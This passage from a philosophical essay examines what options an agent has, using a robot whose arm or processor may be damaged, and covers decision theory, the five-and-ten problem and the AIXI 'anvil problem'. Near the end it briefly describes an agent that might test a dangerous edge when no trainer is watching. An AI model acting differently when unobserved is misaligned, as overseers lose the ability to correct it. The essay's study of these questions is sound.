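Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its arm is cracked. If the arm is sound, a command to press will light the lamp, which is worth 10. If the arm is cracked, it will break before it reaches the switch, which is worth −20. Waiting is worth 0. If we list "press" as an option, the formula calculates expected utility given that the robot presses. The robot presses only if its arm is sound, so the expected utility is 10 and the calculation ignores the possibility of breaking the arm. If we list "decide to press" instead, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and the robot should wait. The second calculation is a better guide because the robot can choose to send the command but cannot choose to have a sound arm.

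Hedden concludes that an agent's options are all and only the decisions it can make at the time. This view also helps with plans that an agent will not complete. In one of his examples, an academic is invited to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, but he believes that if he accepts he will never write it, which would be worst. He seems obliged both to accept and write the article and to decline. If only present decisions are options, the conflict disappears, and he should decide to decline. Similarly, a robot that expects its first press to bring down the beam should evaluate the decision to press now, not a plan of ten presses.

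Hedden reports Michael Bratman's view that you can decide to do something unless you believe the decision would be ineffective. Elizabeth Anscombe was more permissive. She thought a prisoner on the way to interrogation could decide not to betray his comrades, even if he knew he would give in under torture.

The difference matters once the robot has lost its arm. The robot loses the narrow ability to press as soon as the arm comes off. But until it notices the loss, it can still decide to press, so on Hedden's proposal it has the same option as before. Once it notices, it loses that option according to Bratman but not according to Anscombe.

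### Koon's dying duplicates

Hedden saw that outside forces might interfere with decisions too. Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon that monitors a person's brain and intervenes if they are about to make a certain decision. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality do not apply to anyone the demon is obstructing.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, rejects this reply. In Koon's example, you can decide to invest your savings, spend them on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would alter your brain if you were about to choose the woodchipper, but you buy the tickets and the angel does nothing. You can still be criticized for not investing, so the angel has removed one option and left the others. Hedden later limited his reply to demons that block the decision that looks best. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp that prevents you from investing. It would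 still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the tickets.

Koon's main argument needs no demons:

1. Any agent, at any moment, could have a mental duplicate that ceases to exist immediately afterwards, perhaps because a bus hits it.
2. Even a decision takes time, so the duplicate cannot carry out any option.
3. An agent has an option only if it is able to carry it out, so the duplicate has no options.
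4. Agents in the same mental state have the same options.
5. Therefore, no agent ever has any options.

The conclusion is absurd, so at least one premise is false. Denying the second would mean claiming that decisions are instantaneous, which is implausible for any agent that decides by means of a physical process. Koon keeps the ability requirement because, without it, a theory could imply that we ought to do something impossible, such as cure cancer last Tuesday. That leaves the fourth premise to reject, which is a slightly weaker version of Hedden's third requirement. An agent's options must therefore depend partly on the world outside its mind. Koon calls options *external* in this sense, which still allows mental acts to be options.

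This argument applies to the third accident. Two identical robots could be in the same internal state when one is a microsecond away from being under the beam. By Vihvelin's test they would have the same narrow abilities, but the robot about to be under the beam would not last long enough to make a decision. It would already have lost its options, although nothing had touched it yet.

Koon proposes that options are "exhaustive combinations of atomic movements" rather than decisions. An atomic movement specifies what one of the smallest units under the agent's conscious control, such as a muscle or a mental faculty, will do over a short interval. An option assigns one atomic movement to every such unit, provided that the agent can perform them all together. Suppose the robot's arm has three joints, each of which it can bend or hold still, and its processor can either plan ahead or review its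 records. The robot then has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 options. Losing the arm reduces them to two, and losing the processor leaves none. Koon admits that a real human would have far more options than anyone could list.

### Schwarz's first two puzzles

Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* helps explain why philosophers keep moving options inwards, from overt acts to decisions or acts of will. His first puzzle is about agents who do not know what they can do. What someone ought to do from her own perspective seems to depend only on that perspective, but it must also be something she can do. Together, these ideas seem to require that her evidence always guarantees that she can do what she ought to do, and ordinary evidence rarely guarantees this.

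Schwarz adapts Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a physician treating a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but Jill does not know which is which. She ought to give drug A. But if someone has secretly replaced the contents of the package marked A with the lethal drug, Jill can no longer give drug A, although her perspective has not changed. We could describe her option as giving the drug in that package, but the package might be empty, or a seizure might stop her from opening it. To find an option that is certain to be available, we seem to need a special act of trying or "willing".

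The second puzzle is that an agent may be unable to tell its options apart. Jill knows that she can cure her patient with one of two drugs, B or C, but not which one. If "cure the patient" were on her list of options, it would obviously be the best, but she would not know which drug to pick up. A suitable description must let her know which choice it refers to. The robot that has forgotten which of a thousand switches controls the lamp has the same problem, since "press the right switch" would be useless on its list.

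Schwarz answers both puzzles by asking how one might design a robot. The processor chooses among basic motor commands, *X₁*, *X₂* and so on, each of which normally sends a signal down a particular wire. "*X₂*" is only a label and doesn't mean "raise the left arm", but the robot can learn by trial and error that its left arm usually rises after *X₂*. The robot may be uncertain about every effect of *X₂* while taking it for granted that *X₂* is available. Schwarz accepts that the special acts of will are, strictly speaking, fictions, and he uses the same design to explain why we evaluate choices as if they had no causes.

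The design easily accommodates the loss of a limb. Schwarz considers an agent that is 80 per cent confident that its arm was amputated overnight and that it will hallucinate an arm in its place. Seeing an arm should leave that confidence unchanged, because the agent would see the same thing either way. It can still evaluate *X₂* by allowing for the likelihood that no arm will move. The injury changes the command's probable effects, but the command remains an option.

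Schwarz says that a robot making a choice need not consider the possibility that it is switched off and so cannot send any signal. This is reasonable, because a robot that is switched off is not making a choice. But it does not follow that a crushed robot still has *X₂* as an option. Schwarz's list contains what an agent may take for granted while it deliberates, whereas Koon is asking what the agent can actually do. The list does not apply after the third accident, because the robot is no longer deliberating.

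### A brain without outputs

In the usual story of a brain in a vat, a computer reads the brain's motor signals and supplies matching sensations. That brain has outputs, much like a person who controls an artificial body. In a variant, the vat keeps the brain alive and conscious, but its motor nerves connect to nothing and no device reads its activity.

This brain cannot perform any overt action, because it cannot make anything move. By Miller's standard it is not an agent, since it cannot manipulate anything outside itself. But it can still add two numbers or imagine a tree, which Himmelreich counts as mental actions. If it doesn't know its situation, it can also try to raise an arm, as Landry's patient did. Once it finds out, on Bratman's view it can no longer decide to raise an arm, but it can still decide what to think about. Koon's account similarly leaves it with whatever combinations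 of mental acts it can perform.

As with the cut wire, whether these options are effective depends on the outcome in question. If the brain cares only whether a lamp in the next room is lit, all its choices lead to the same result, and it has no reason to prefer one to another. But if it wants to finish a mathematical proof in its head, working on the next step and daydreaming lead to different results. The brain still has options, even though it has lost its influence over the outside world.

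The remaining options still have a physical basis. The brain needs oxygen and working nerve cells to do a sum, just as the robot needs a working processor to make a decision. If the vat stops supplying oxygen, the brain will soon be unable to decide or try to do anything.

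## How part of a physical world can have more than one possible action

Deciding is a physical process, whether in a brain or in a robot's processor, so its result is a fact about the physical world. The robot in our example will either press the switch or wait. If its processor is deterministic, someone who knew its program, its memory and the signals from its camera could predict that it will wait, just as they could predict where a falling beam will land. The beam has only one possible landing place, so it is not obvious why the robot should have two possible actions.

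Alexei, the video-game player, does not have this problem, because he is outside his game. The robot is part of its world, and only one course of events takes place there.

### A definition of "can" for machines

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that could reason about its alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". They represent the world as a system of interacting automata, which are machines that change state in discrete steps. At each step, an automaton's current state determines the signals it sends, and that state and the signals it receives determine its next state. The starting states therefore determine everything that happens.

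McCarthy and Hayes determine what an automaton *p* can do by replacing the lines that carry its output signals with input lines from outside the system, which can carry any signal. The automaton can bring about a condition π if some sequence of signals on these lines would eventually put the system into a state where π holds.

They illustrate this with three automata whose states are numbers, all starting at 0. At each step, automaton 2 adds to its own state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3. Automaton 1 sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step. Automaton 3 always sends 0. Automaton 2's state therefore runs 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never 1. But automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, because sending a 1 at the first step would have done so. Automaton 3 cannot, because the 2 from automaton 1 arrives whatever automaton 3 sends, and no signal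 is negative.

In a revision of this argument, McCarthy (2000) adds that automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1 "but won't". He credits the phrase "I can, but I won't" to his four-year-old daughter, Sarah.

McCarthy and Hayes justify the definition by noting that a machine that decides by reasoning has not computed what it will do until it finishes reasoning. They argue that it is therefore appropriate for the machine to consider itself able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

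The definition changes only the automaton's output lines. The automaton stays in the system, receives its usual signals and keeps changing state, so its internal rules still affect what it can do to itself. In the example, the state of automaton 1 rises by one at each step, and nothing it sends will stop this. "Remove the part and ask what could be done from its place" is therefore not quite an accurate summary. The definition leaves out only the rule that determines the automaton's outputs from its state. But without that rule, the state cannot affect anything else, so the automaton's internal structure makes no difference to what it can do to the rest of the world. McCarthy and Hayes admit that it is "somewhat counter-intuitive" for a person's abilities to depend on position rather than on characteristics.

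They also offer two versions of the definition for systems that receive signals from outside. Suppose a visitor holds up a red or a green card and sets up the lamp to match. With the red card, the lamp lights only if the robot presses, and with the green card, only if it waits. The stricter version requires a single sequence of outputs that works whatever the visitor does, so the robot cannot light the lamp. The milder version requires only that some automaton in the robot's place would succeed by responding to the card, so the robot can light the lamp even if its own program does not respond to cards.

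### A program that always waits

Suppose the processor sends 1 to press the switch and 0 to wait, and its program sends 0 whatever happens. To apply the definition, we replace the processor's output line with a free input and send a 1 along it. The arm moves, the switch closes and the lamp lights. The robot therefore "can" light the lamp, although its program will never make it do so.

We would get the same result if someone attached the output line to a brick in place of the processor. A brick is not an agent, and it would not change its behaviour if someone rewired the switch. So "can" in this sense describes what signals from a certain place would do. It is not an ability as philosophers use the word, since only agents have abilities.

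In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) defines a different notion that does depend on internal structure. A system has simple free will if it works out the consequences of alternative actions and then takes the one it prefers. Most chess programs do this. Ken Thompson's programs for endgames with five or fewer pieces instead look up each move in a table, so they lack simple free will even if they make the same moves as a program that has it. The program that always waits lacks it too. We can therefore say that this program "can" light the lamp, in the 1969 sense, but does not choose to wait.

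### Damage inside and outside the cut

We can represent a crushed processor as an automaton stuck sending 0 forever, like the program that always waits. If the cable from the processor to the arm is intact, a 1 on that cable would still light the lamp, so by the 1969 definition the crushed processor "can" light it.

The answer may change if the beam also severs the cable. If the cable is part of the outside system, the free signals enter at the processor's end and never reach the arm, so the robot cannot light the lamp. If the cable is part of the robot, the free signals enter at the motor, beyond the damage, and the robot still "can". We could also count the arm as part of the robot, in which case the robot's outputs are the pushes of its fingertip on the switch. The table shows whether the robot "can" light the lamp for each choice. The "cut" is the place where the modeller replaces outputs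 with free inputs.

| | cut at the processor's output | cut at the motor's input | cut at the fingertip |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp wire severed | no | no | no |
| arm torn off | no | no | yes |
| processor crushed, cable severed | no | yes | yes |
| processor crushed, cable intact | yes | yes | yes |

Only damage between the cut and the lamp takes away something the robot "can" do. Damage on the robot's side of the cut makes no difference, however severe it is, because the definition supplies the missing outputs. If the cut is at the fingertip, for example, we have to imagine the fingertip pushing the switch even though the arm is lying on the floor.

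An identical processor running in another room doesn't change the table, because the definition treats only one automaton's outputs as free, and not the copy's outputs or anything else.

McCarthy and Hayes noticed that moving the cut within the human body has a similar effect. If they cut at the joints, they can ask whether a man is able to fit through a hole. But they also have to say that he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If they cut where nerve signals enter the muscles, the limits of his muscles count, so he can no longer jump over the building. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he never learned how, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

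They imagine an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, where the man's knowledge is stored. This gives a sense of "can" closer to the ordinary one. If the cut is made at this organ, the man cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it. They conclude that no single notion of "can" is best. In a 1984 letter, *Free will and determinism*, McCarthy still defended the definition but thought the 1969 paper had not made clear enough how many different systems of automata are needed to cover the useful senses of "can".

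The modeller must also choose how to represent destruction. A crushed processor can be treated as an automaton in a new state, so that its output line stays in the model and we can still put free signals on it, or the crash can remove the line from the model, leaving nothing to free. The 1969 system has fixed connections, which McCarthy and Hayes call inadequate because a person may handle any object in a room. The same limitation makes the system poorly suited to modelling accidents that destroy connections.

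### Choices as interventions

The theory of causal models associated with Judea Pearl uses much the same operation. A causal model has an equation for each variable that gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, the modeller replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Suppose the robot presses the switch only in the evening, when the room gets dark. If you see it press, you can infer that it is evening. But if you set its output to "press" at noon, it will still be noon. In symbols, with *do(press)* for the intervention:

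*P(evening | press) = 1*

*P(evening | do(press)) = P(evening)*

In this model, an automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of interventions on its outputs would produce it. An intervention doesn't need to correspond to anything the robot could physically do, so we can intervene even on the output of a crushed processor. The model determines what would follow, but this does not mean that anything in the robot can make the change.

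MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, use causal models to describe agents. In their example, Mr Jones's decision whether to turn on his sprinkler is a variable with two possible values. The decision may have causes, and other people may be able to predict it, but there has to be a sense in which it could go either way. If the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may have it relative to a larger model in which he can walk around the garden. A severed lamp wire affects the robot in the same way. MacDermott and colleagues do not use "agent" for a completely paralysed person, who has no way to act.

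They also distinguish between changes an agent can adapt its policy to and changes it can't. If someone severs the lamp wire before the robot has settled on a policy, the robot may learn not to press. If the wire breaks afterwards, the robot may keep pressing to no effect. In both cases, intervening on the output shows that pressing no longer lights the lamp.

### Why choices seem to have no causes

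Schwarz finds it puzzling that we evaluate choices as though they were interventions from outside, considering what would follow from each and ignoring what might have led to it, even though choices have causes. In his example, Jack can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine with a driver for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be silly to recommend it on the grounds that, if he took it, he would be rich. We also don't recommend the bus on the grounds that, if he took the limousine, he would have to have a brain tumour.

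The puzzle is harder in a deterministic world. Jocasta believes that the universe obeys a certain set of deterministic laws, *L*. Someone asks her whether it does, and she says yes. She only wants to tell the truth, so this seems to be the right answer. But what would have happened if she had said no?

If we keep the past fixed, the laws would have made her say yes, so a world in which she says no breaks *L*, and "no" would have been true there. The problem is worse if she is only 99 per cent confident in *L*. "Yes" then has a 99 per cent chance of being true, but "no" seems almost certain to be true, because if *L* holds, her saying no would have broken it, and if *L* fails, "no" is true anyway. By this reasoning she should say no, which is absurd.

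If we instead keep the laws fixed and suppose that the past would have been different, the same difficulty returns, because someone could ask Jocasta about a past event that would have been different if she had said no. We would like to keep both the laws and the past fixed while changing her answer, but that is impossible in a deterministic world.

The 1969 definition avoids most of this trouble by keeping the starting state and every equation except the one for the automaton's outputs. Dropping that equation is harmless when the question is about a lamp, because the lamp responds to the signal whether or not the signal obeyed an equation. It does not help Jocasta, who is asking whether the laws hold. If *L* includes the law that governs her answer, freeing her answer interferes with what she is trying to describe.

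Indeterminism would not give us the kind of options we want either. If our choices were random events, we could have several options without any power over the laws or the past. But as Schwarz points out, when we ask what someone should do, we are not asking how a random process should turn out.

Schwarz's solution is to build the cut into the agent's beliefs. His robot has information about what is likely to follow from the motor command *X₂*, but none about what would lead it to choose *X₂*. He designs it this way for a practical reason: if the robot believed that choosing *X₂* was correlated with a happier past, it might choose *X₂* for that reason, although it can't influence the past. The robot falsely represents its choices as uncaused, but this leads to better decisions. Schwarz suspects that the only correct alternative would represent agents as physical systems, and he expects that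 it would be much harder to use.

The robot doesn't need to be sure that it will have the same commands later. Schwarz notes that a deliberating agent may doubt whether it will still exist. The agent needs to be sure only of what it could choose if it survives and remains an agent. The robot can therefore consider a future in which the beam has crushed it without assuming that it would have any options there.

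### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about itself as one more part of the world, without such a cut, may choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a problem in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should obviously take the ten, but some agents that reason carefully about their own behaviour do not.

The simplest trouble is division by zero. A common way to evaluate an action *A* is to ask how probable each outcome *B* is, given that the agent takes it:

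*P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)*

If the agent knows that it will not take *A*, then *P(A)* and *P(A and B)* are both 0, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that knows its program well enough to predict its own action therefore cannot use this formula to evaluate the actions it will not take.

One might hope to do better with logic. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and the program of its universe. The universe pays 10 if the agent takes the ten and 5 if it takes the five. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of this form, in which *x* and *y* may be 0, 5 or 10:

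*If I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y.*

The agent takes the five if it finds such a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the five is worth less than the ten.

The explanation depends on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Writing □*P* for "*P* is provable", the theorem is:

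*□(□P → P) → □P*

In words, if you can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then you can prove *P* itself. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose *P* is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof.
2. In this proof, *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so the agent takes the five.
3. The universe pays 5, which makes the first half of *P* true.
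4. The agent does not take the ten. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is true as well.
5. So if *P* is provable, it is true. The agent's logic can prove this, because it can carry out steps 1 to 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent takes the five because it can prove that the ten would be worth nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the five. Searching longer would not correct the mistake, since it would make the agent more certain to find the proof.

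The agent has not proved anything false, although the argument looks circular and *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post that sets it out in symbols, questions whether it is valid. The agent does not take the ten, so the logician's "if" statement about taking the ten is true. By the same logic, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million dollars" is also true. The mistake is to use such a statement to predict what would happen if the agent acted differently.

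Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly by making the ten the default and the five the result of finding a proof. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what its actions are worth and then take the better one. If it looks at short proofs first, it will take the ten in this simple universe, because a short proof shows that each bill is worth its face value. But in a universe that behaves the same way and is harder to predict, that proof is longer. The spurious proof is hardly any longer, because it does not depend on working out how the universe behaves, so the agent may find it first.

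*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, another forum post, proposes a repair. For each action, the agent considers a copy of itself that differs only in taking that action immediately when it reaches the present decision. If the agent can prove that one of these copies would do best, it takes that copy's action. In the simple case this should lead it to take the ten, since the copy that takes the ten gets 10 whatever the original agent can prove. The repair works by restoring the cut, so that the copy's output no longer depends on its deliberation, just as an automaton's output no longer depends on its state in the 1969 definition. The repair may still give the wrong answer if something else in the world responds to the agent's real program, because the copies run a different one.

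### Imagining a different action as damage

One response is that no physical agent can be certain of its own behaviour, because even if it knows its program perfectly, its hardware might fail. The other action therefore has a small but nonzero probability, and the formula no longer divides by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that uncertainty makes the formula usable but doesn't make its answers sensible. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem may still reason badly about that case. They also credit Bensinger with the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path at a fork. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane and many other bad things would follow, so it goes left.

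Suppose that going right is worth 10 to an undamaged robot and going left is worth 1. The robot is certain that it will go right only if a cosmic ray has damaged it, and a damaged robot will probably wreck itself, so its expected utility given that it goes right is −100. It therefore goes left and gets 1. The robot has used the formula correctly, and its beliefs about itself are accurate. But going right would not cause the damage, and an undamaged robot that chose to go right would get 10.

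This is the backward reasoning that Schwarz rules out in the case of Jack and the limousine. The robot has a working processor, working wheels and an open path to the right, so it has both the narrow and the wide abilities needed to go right. Yet it represents going right only as an injury to itself. Because it never goes right, it never discovers that the path was safe.

One way to correct such beliefs is *epsilon-exploration*, in which an agent takes each action with some small probability so that it can eventually learn what the action leads to. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a forum post about agents that assign probabilities to logical statements, describes exploration as one attempted fix for the same problem in those agents. It names the "chicken rule" as the equivalent for agents that rely on proofs. Demski and Garrabrant describe a version of this idea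 in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one.

Exploration helps the robot at the fork, but an agent may learn the wrong lesson from it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read its program. The applicant might gain from stealing as a rare random experiment, because the interviewer cannot predict it or may excuse it as a one-off. But the interviewer would not hire an applicant that stole as a settled habit. An experiment shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action for reasons. Exploration is also a poor way to learn about actions that destroy the agent. A robot that pulled away the prop under the beam as an experiment would be destroyed before it could use the result.

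### Whether the cut is discovered or chosen

The five-and-ten problem looks easy from the outside because we can put an agent into it, see how much money it gets, and try another agent if it does badly. Demski and Garrabrant observe that we can do this only because we have already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with "a hole for the agent". They call making this division most of the work. The milder version of "can" for systems with external inputs involves the same hole, since under it a robot can do something if some automaton in its place would succeed. An agent inside the world is not given this hole, and it cannot observe its relation to its surroundings as a function from actions to results.

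Demski and Garrabrant don't think we can dismiss the problem by calling such hypotheticals subjective. People take the ten without difficulty. Someone who knows she will take it may have odd ideas about taking the five, such as that she would have to be blind to do it, but she still sees that she would end up with less money. Intelligent agents evidently do something that solves the problem, even if we don't yet know how to describe it.

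McCarthy and Hayes argue that we can discover the right way to divide the world. They imagine two Martians watching people in a room. One divides the scene into people, and the other puts all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The first Martian can point out that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads, and that it will continue to do so after the meeting.

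McCarthy and Hayes use a counting argument to conclude that our customary division of the world into people and things almost certainly has "a unique, objective and usually preferred status", although they do not work out the numbers. We can represent an automaton with *k* states and no inputs as two interacting parts by writing its states into the cells of a table, with one row for each state of one part and one column for each state of the other. There are a great many ways to fill in the table, but only a few automata allow a division in which the parts exchange few different signals. So if the world has one such division, a second, really different one would be very unusual.

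This is a good reason to reject the Martian's grouping of the heads, but a much weaker guide to where a robot ends. A processor, a cable and an arm form a chain with a narrow connection at each link, so a world that contains them can be divided well in several ways. McCarthy and Hayes themselves divide the human body in three different places. The disagreements in the table of accidents are all about links in such a chain.

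We therefore have some choice about where to make the cut. Once we have decided where the free signals enter, the wires, motors and switches determine whether any of them would light the lamp. Our purpose in asking also limits where we can make the cut. An engineer checking an arm can reasonably make it at the motor, even when no processor is attached. A robot deciding what to do needs the cut at the output of its own deliberation, because it has not yet settled what that output will be.

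This also shows why it is odd to say that a crushed processor "can" light the lamp. McCarthy and Hayes justified their definition by pointing to the position of a machine that has not yet computed what it will do. A working processor is in that position, but a crushed one no longer computes anything. We can still put free signals on its output line and learn something true about the cable and the arm, but the reason for treating those signals as the robot's options no longer applies.

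## Agents modelled from outside the world, and how such models represent death

A working processor can treat its next output as open because it has not computed that output yet. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, goes further and treats every output it will ever send as its own to choose, whatever happens to its machine in the meantime. A single formula defines the agent, so we can see exactly where this assumption comes in.

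### The formula

AIXI combines several older ideas, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces to their sources. An agent can use Bellman's equation to plan for the highest expected reward if it knows the probability of each response from its environment. AIXI does not know these probabilities, so it takes a Bayesian average over many hypotheses about the environment. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence, a principle from Epicurus, and favours the simpler ones, as Ockham did. The hypotheses are programs for a Turing machine, and AIXI measures their simplicity by their length, following Solomonoff and Kolmogorov.

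At each step, the agent sends an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which contains an observation and a reward *r*. Suppose it is now at step *k* and its task ends at step *m*. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses

*aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[eₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)*

where

*ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))*, summed over every program *q* that outputs *e₁…eₘ* when given *a₁…aₘ*.

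The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) is the agent's belief about its environment. Each program *q* is one hypothesis, and *ℓ(q)* is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight. A program that would have output different percepts from those the agent has already seen drops out of the sum.
- *rₖ + … + rₘ* is the total reward from now until the end.
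- Each *Σ[e]* adds up the results for all the percepts that might arrive at that step, weighted by *ξ*.
- Each *max[a]* picks the best action at a future step, given everything the agent will have seen by then.
- *argmax[aₖ]* returns the best action for the present step.

Suppose only two programs fit everything our robot has seen. In the first, which is 100 bits long, pressing the switch lights the lamp. In the second, which is 102 bits long, someone has just cut the wire, so pressing does nothing. The two extra bits give the second program a quarter of the first one's weight, so the probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. If a lit lamp is worth 1 and only one step remains, pressing is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0, so the robot presses. If the lamp stays dark, the first program drops out, and the robot has learned that pressing no longer works.

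AIXI can deal with a lost arm in the same way, because its camera will show that the command to press no longer moves anything. In both cases "press" remains in the action set, but the agent learns that it is no longer an effective option.

Running the formula exactly would require infinite computation, but Hutter reports that an approximation has learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules.

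### The choices that the formula takes for granted

To decide what to do now, AIXI has to make an assumption about what it will do later, and the later *max* terms express the assumption that it will choose the best action. This is reasonable as long as the machine works, but the formula keeps the same terms for the steps after a beam has fallen on the processor. *Anvil Problem*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that AIXI assumes it will go on choosing the maximising action even if something has predictably destroyed the machine. This is what *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* means by a policy that events do not overwrite.

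In McCarthy and Hayes's terms, AIXI makes the cut at its own output and treats the signals there as permanently free. As we saw, their definition implies that a crushed processor "can" still light the lamp if its cable is intact. An engineer could use that result to test the cable, but AIXI plans as if it could still choose its outputs after its processor was crushed.

One obstacle to AIXI discovering that it is a machine in the room is that its hypotheses are *lower semicomputable*, meaning that a program can approximate their probabilities from below by raising its estimates step by step. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that AIXI itself does not belong to this class, so an environment that contains another AIXI may not belong to it either. If it does not, any guarantee that assumes the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses no longer applies. The same problem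 arises in the fourth accident, in which a copy of the agent runs in the next room.

### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, drew the best-known conclusion from this. *Anvil Problem* quotes his claim that AIXI and AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits program length and running time, will eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

Suppose that the robot whose arm can pull away the prop under the beam runs AIXI. It may have watched beams crush other machines, and it can predict what its camera would show as the beam came down, but it has never received a percept after its own processor was destroyed. Some short programs that fit its history predict that the lamp will light whenever the robot sends "press", whether or not the beam has fallen. Under these programs, the robot loses no reward by pulling the prop, because the formula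 assumes that it will send the best command at every later step. If enough other programs predict a large reward under the fallen beam, the robot will pull the prop to find out whether the reward is there.

Whether AIXI will do this depends on its rewards and on what it has already learned, so Yudkowsky's wording is too strong. But the formula gives AIXI no general reason to protect its processor.

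The robot may not know that its commands will have no effect after the beam falls, but evidence could correct this ignorance about the environment. It also makes a separate error in assuming that something will still be choosing those commands. No percept can correct this assumption, because it is part of the formula.

The second error is easier to see when damage leaves the robot running. Suppose the robot knows that switch 417, out of a thousand, controls the lamp, and that a nearby magnet would erase this record. A careful planner would keep away from the magnet. AIXI chooses each future action using its whole history, so its plan for the time after the erasure still includes pressing switch 417. The plan relies on information the machine will no longer have, and AIXI sees no harm in losing the record. If it has learned to expect some trouble near magnets, it may keep its distance, but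 not because it would lose its memory.

### Whether experience could make AIXI careful

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, tests a long series of possible repairs in a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of the theory. Xia first suggests giving the agent hardware sensors, such as a scanner that reports the state of each of its transistors. Bensinger answers that the agent would learn to predict the scanner's reports, just as it predicts its camera's images, but would still calculate its future actions as though they followed from an intact memory.

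Letting the agent learn from partial damage is more promising. Engineers could stick a magnet to one fuse and let the agent see that its right arm slows down. After many such lessons, it would know which changes to the hardware go with which changes in the body's behaviour, and it could extrapolate to what an anvil would do. Bensinger objects that the agent cannot learn from tampering that makes it forget the tampering. *Anvil Problem* also mentions an argument that a different rule for AIXI's behaviour after unplanned actions might solve the problem in practice. Under such a rule, the agent works out what it would have chosen in the past and compares this with what its body visibly did. It can infer from any mismatch that something has interfered, and it has reason to avoid causes of permanent interference.

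A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* proposes a case in which the lessons need not damage the agent's reasoning. Suppose AIXI runs on data-sharing machines in different cities, and whenever someone destroys one, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. It could surely infer that losing all the machines would leave it unable to see or act anywhere. This seems right, so AIXI can learn about a loss of effective options, though what it learns is still a fact about the consequences of its commands. Another commenter points out that watching a twin be destroyed would not teach AIXI what the end of its own percepts is like, because the sight of the smashed twin is another percept.

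Trainers could also use rewards. In Xia's version, a human lowers the agent's reward as it begins to lift an anvil and raises it as the agent moves away from a volcano. The agent doesn't need to understand death to learn this. But *The Problem with AIXI* raises several difficulties:

- Some dangers give no warning. It is easy to teach a laboratory robot to stay away from cliffs, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge.
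- The agent learns what its trainers regard as deadly. If a threat is strange enough that they wouldn't notice it, the agent will expect no punishment and take no care.
- Small punishments near the edge do not rule out a large reward at the bottom.
- The agent may notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and test the edge when nobody is there.

In reply to the third point, Xia suggests that trainers could teach the agent to expect a very large but finite punishment at the bottom. Bensinger grants that this could keep the agent from jumping but warns that fear of the punishment might then dominate everything it does. Its safety would also depend on the trainers persuading an excellent predictor to expect a punishment that would never arrive.

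The remaining replies try to include death among the agent's hypotheses. Xia suggests a special symbol for death that nothing else can follow, or programs that halt. Bensinger replies that any program that fits the robot's history and then predicts an endless blank needs extra bits for the instruction to go blank, so a shorter program will fit the same history and carry on as before. Similarly, someone who has had an implausible series of toaster accidents this morning will expect another accident, and hardly anyone would conclude that the universe will cease to exist the next time they make toast.

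Xia points out that a sequence such as 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 suggests 2 and then an endless run of zeros. Bensinger replies that the experiences leading up to a fall from a cliff rarely resemble such a sequence. This is a good reason to expect AIXI to underestimate the risk of death when it has little relevant evidence, but not to conclude that the hypothesis must stay improbable after lessons with magnets. A program that includes the physics of the robot's hardware might explain those lessons more briefly than one that lists them as exceptions.

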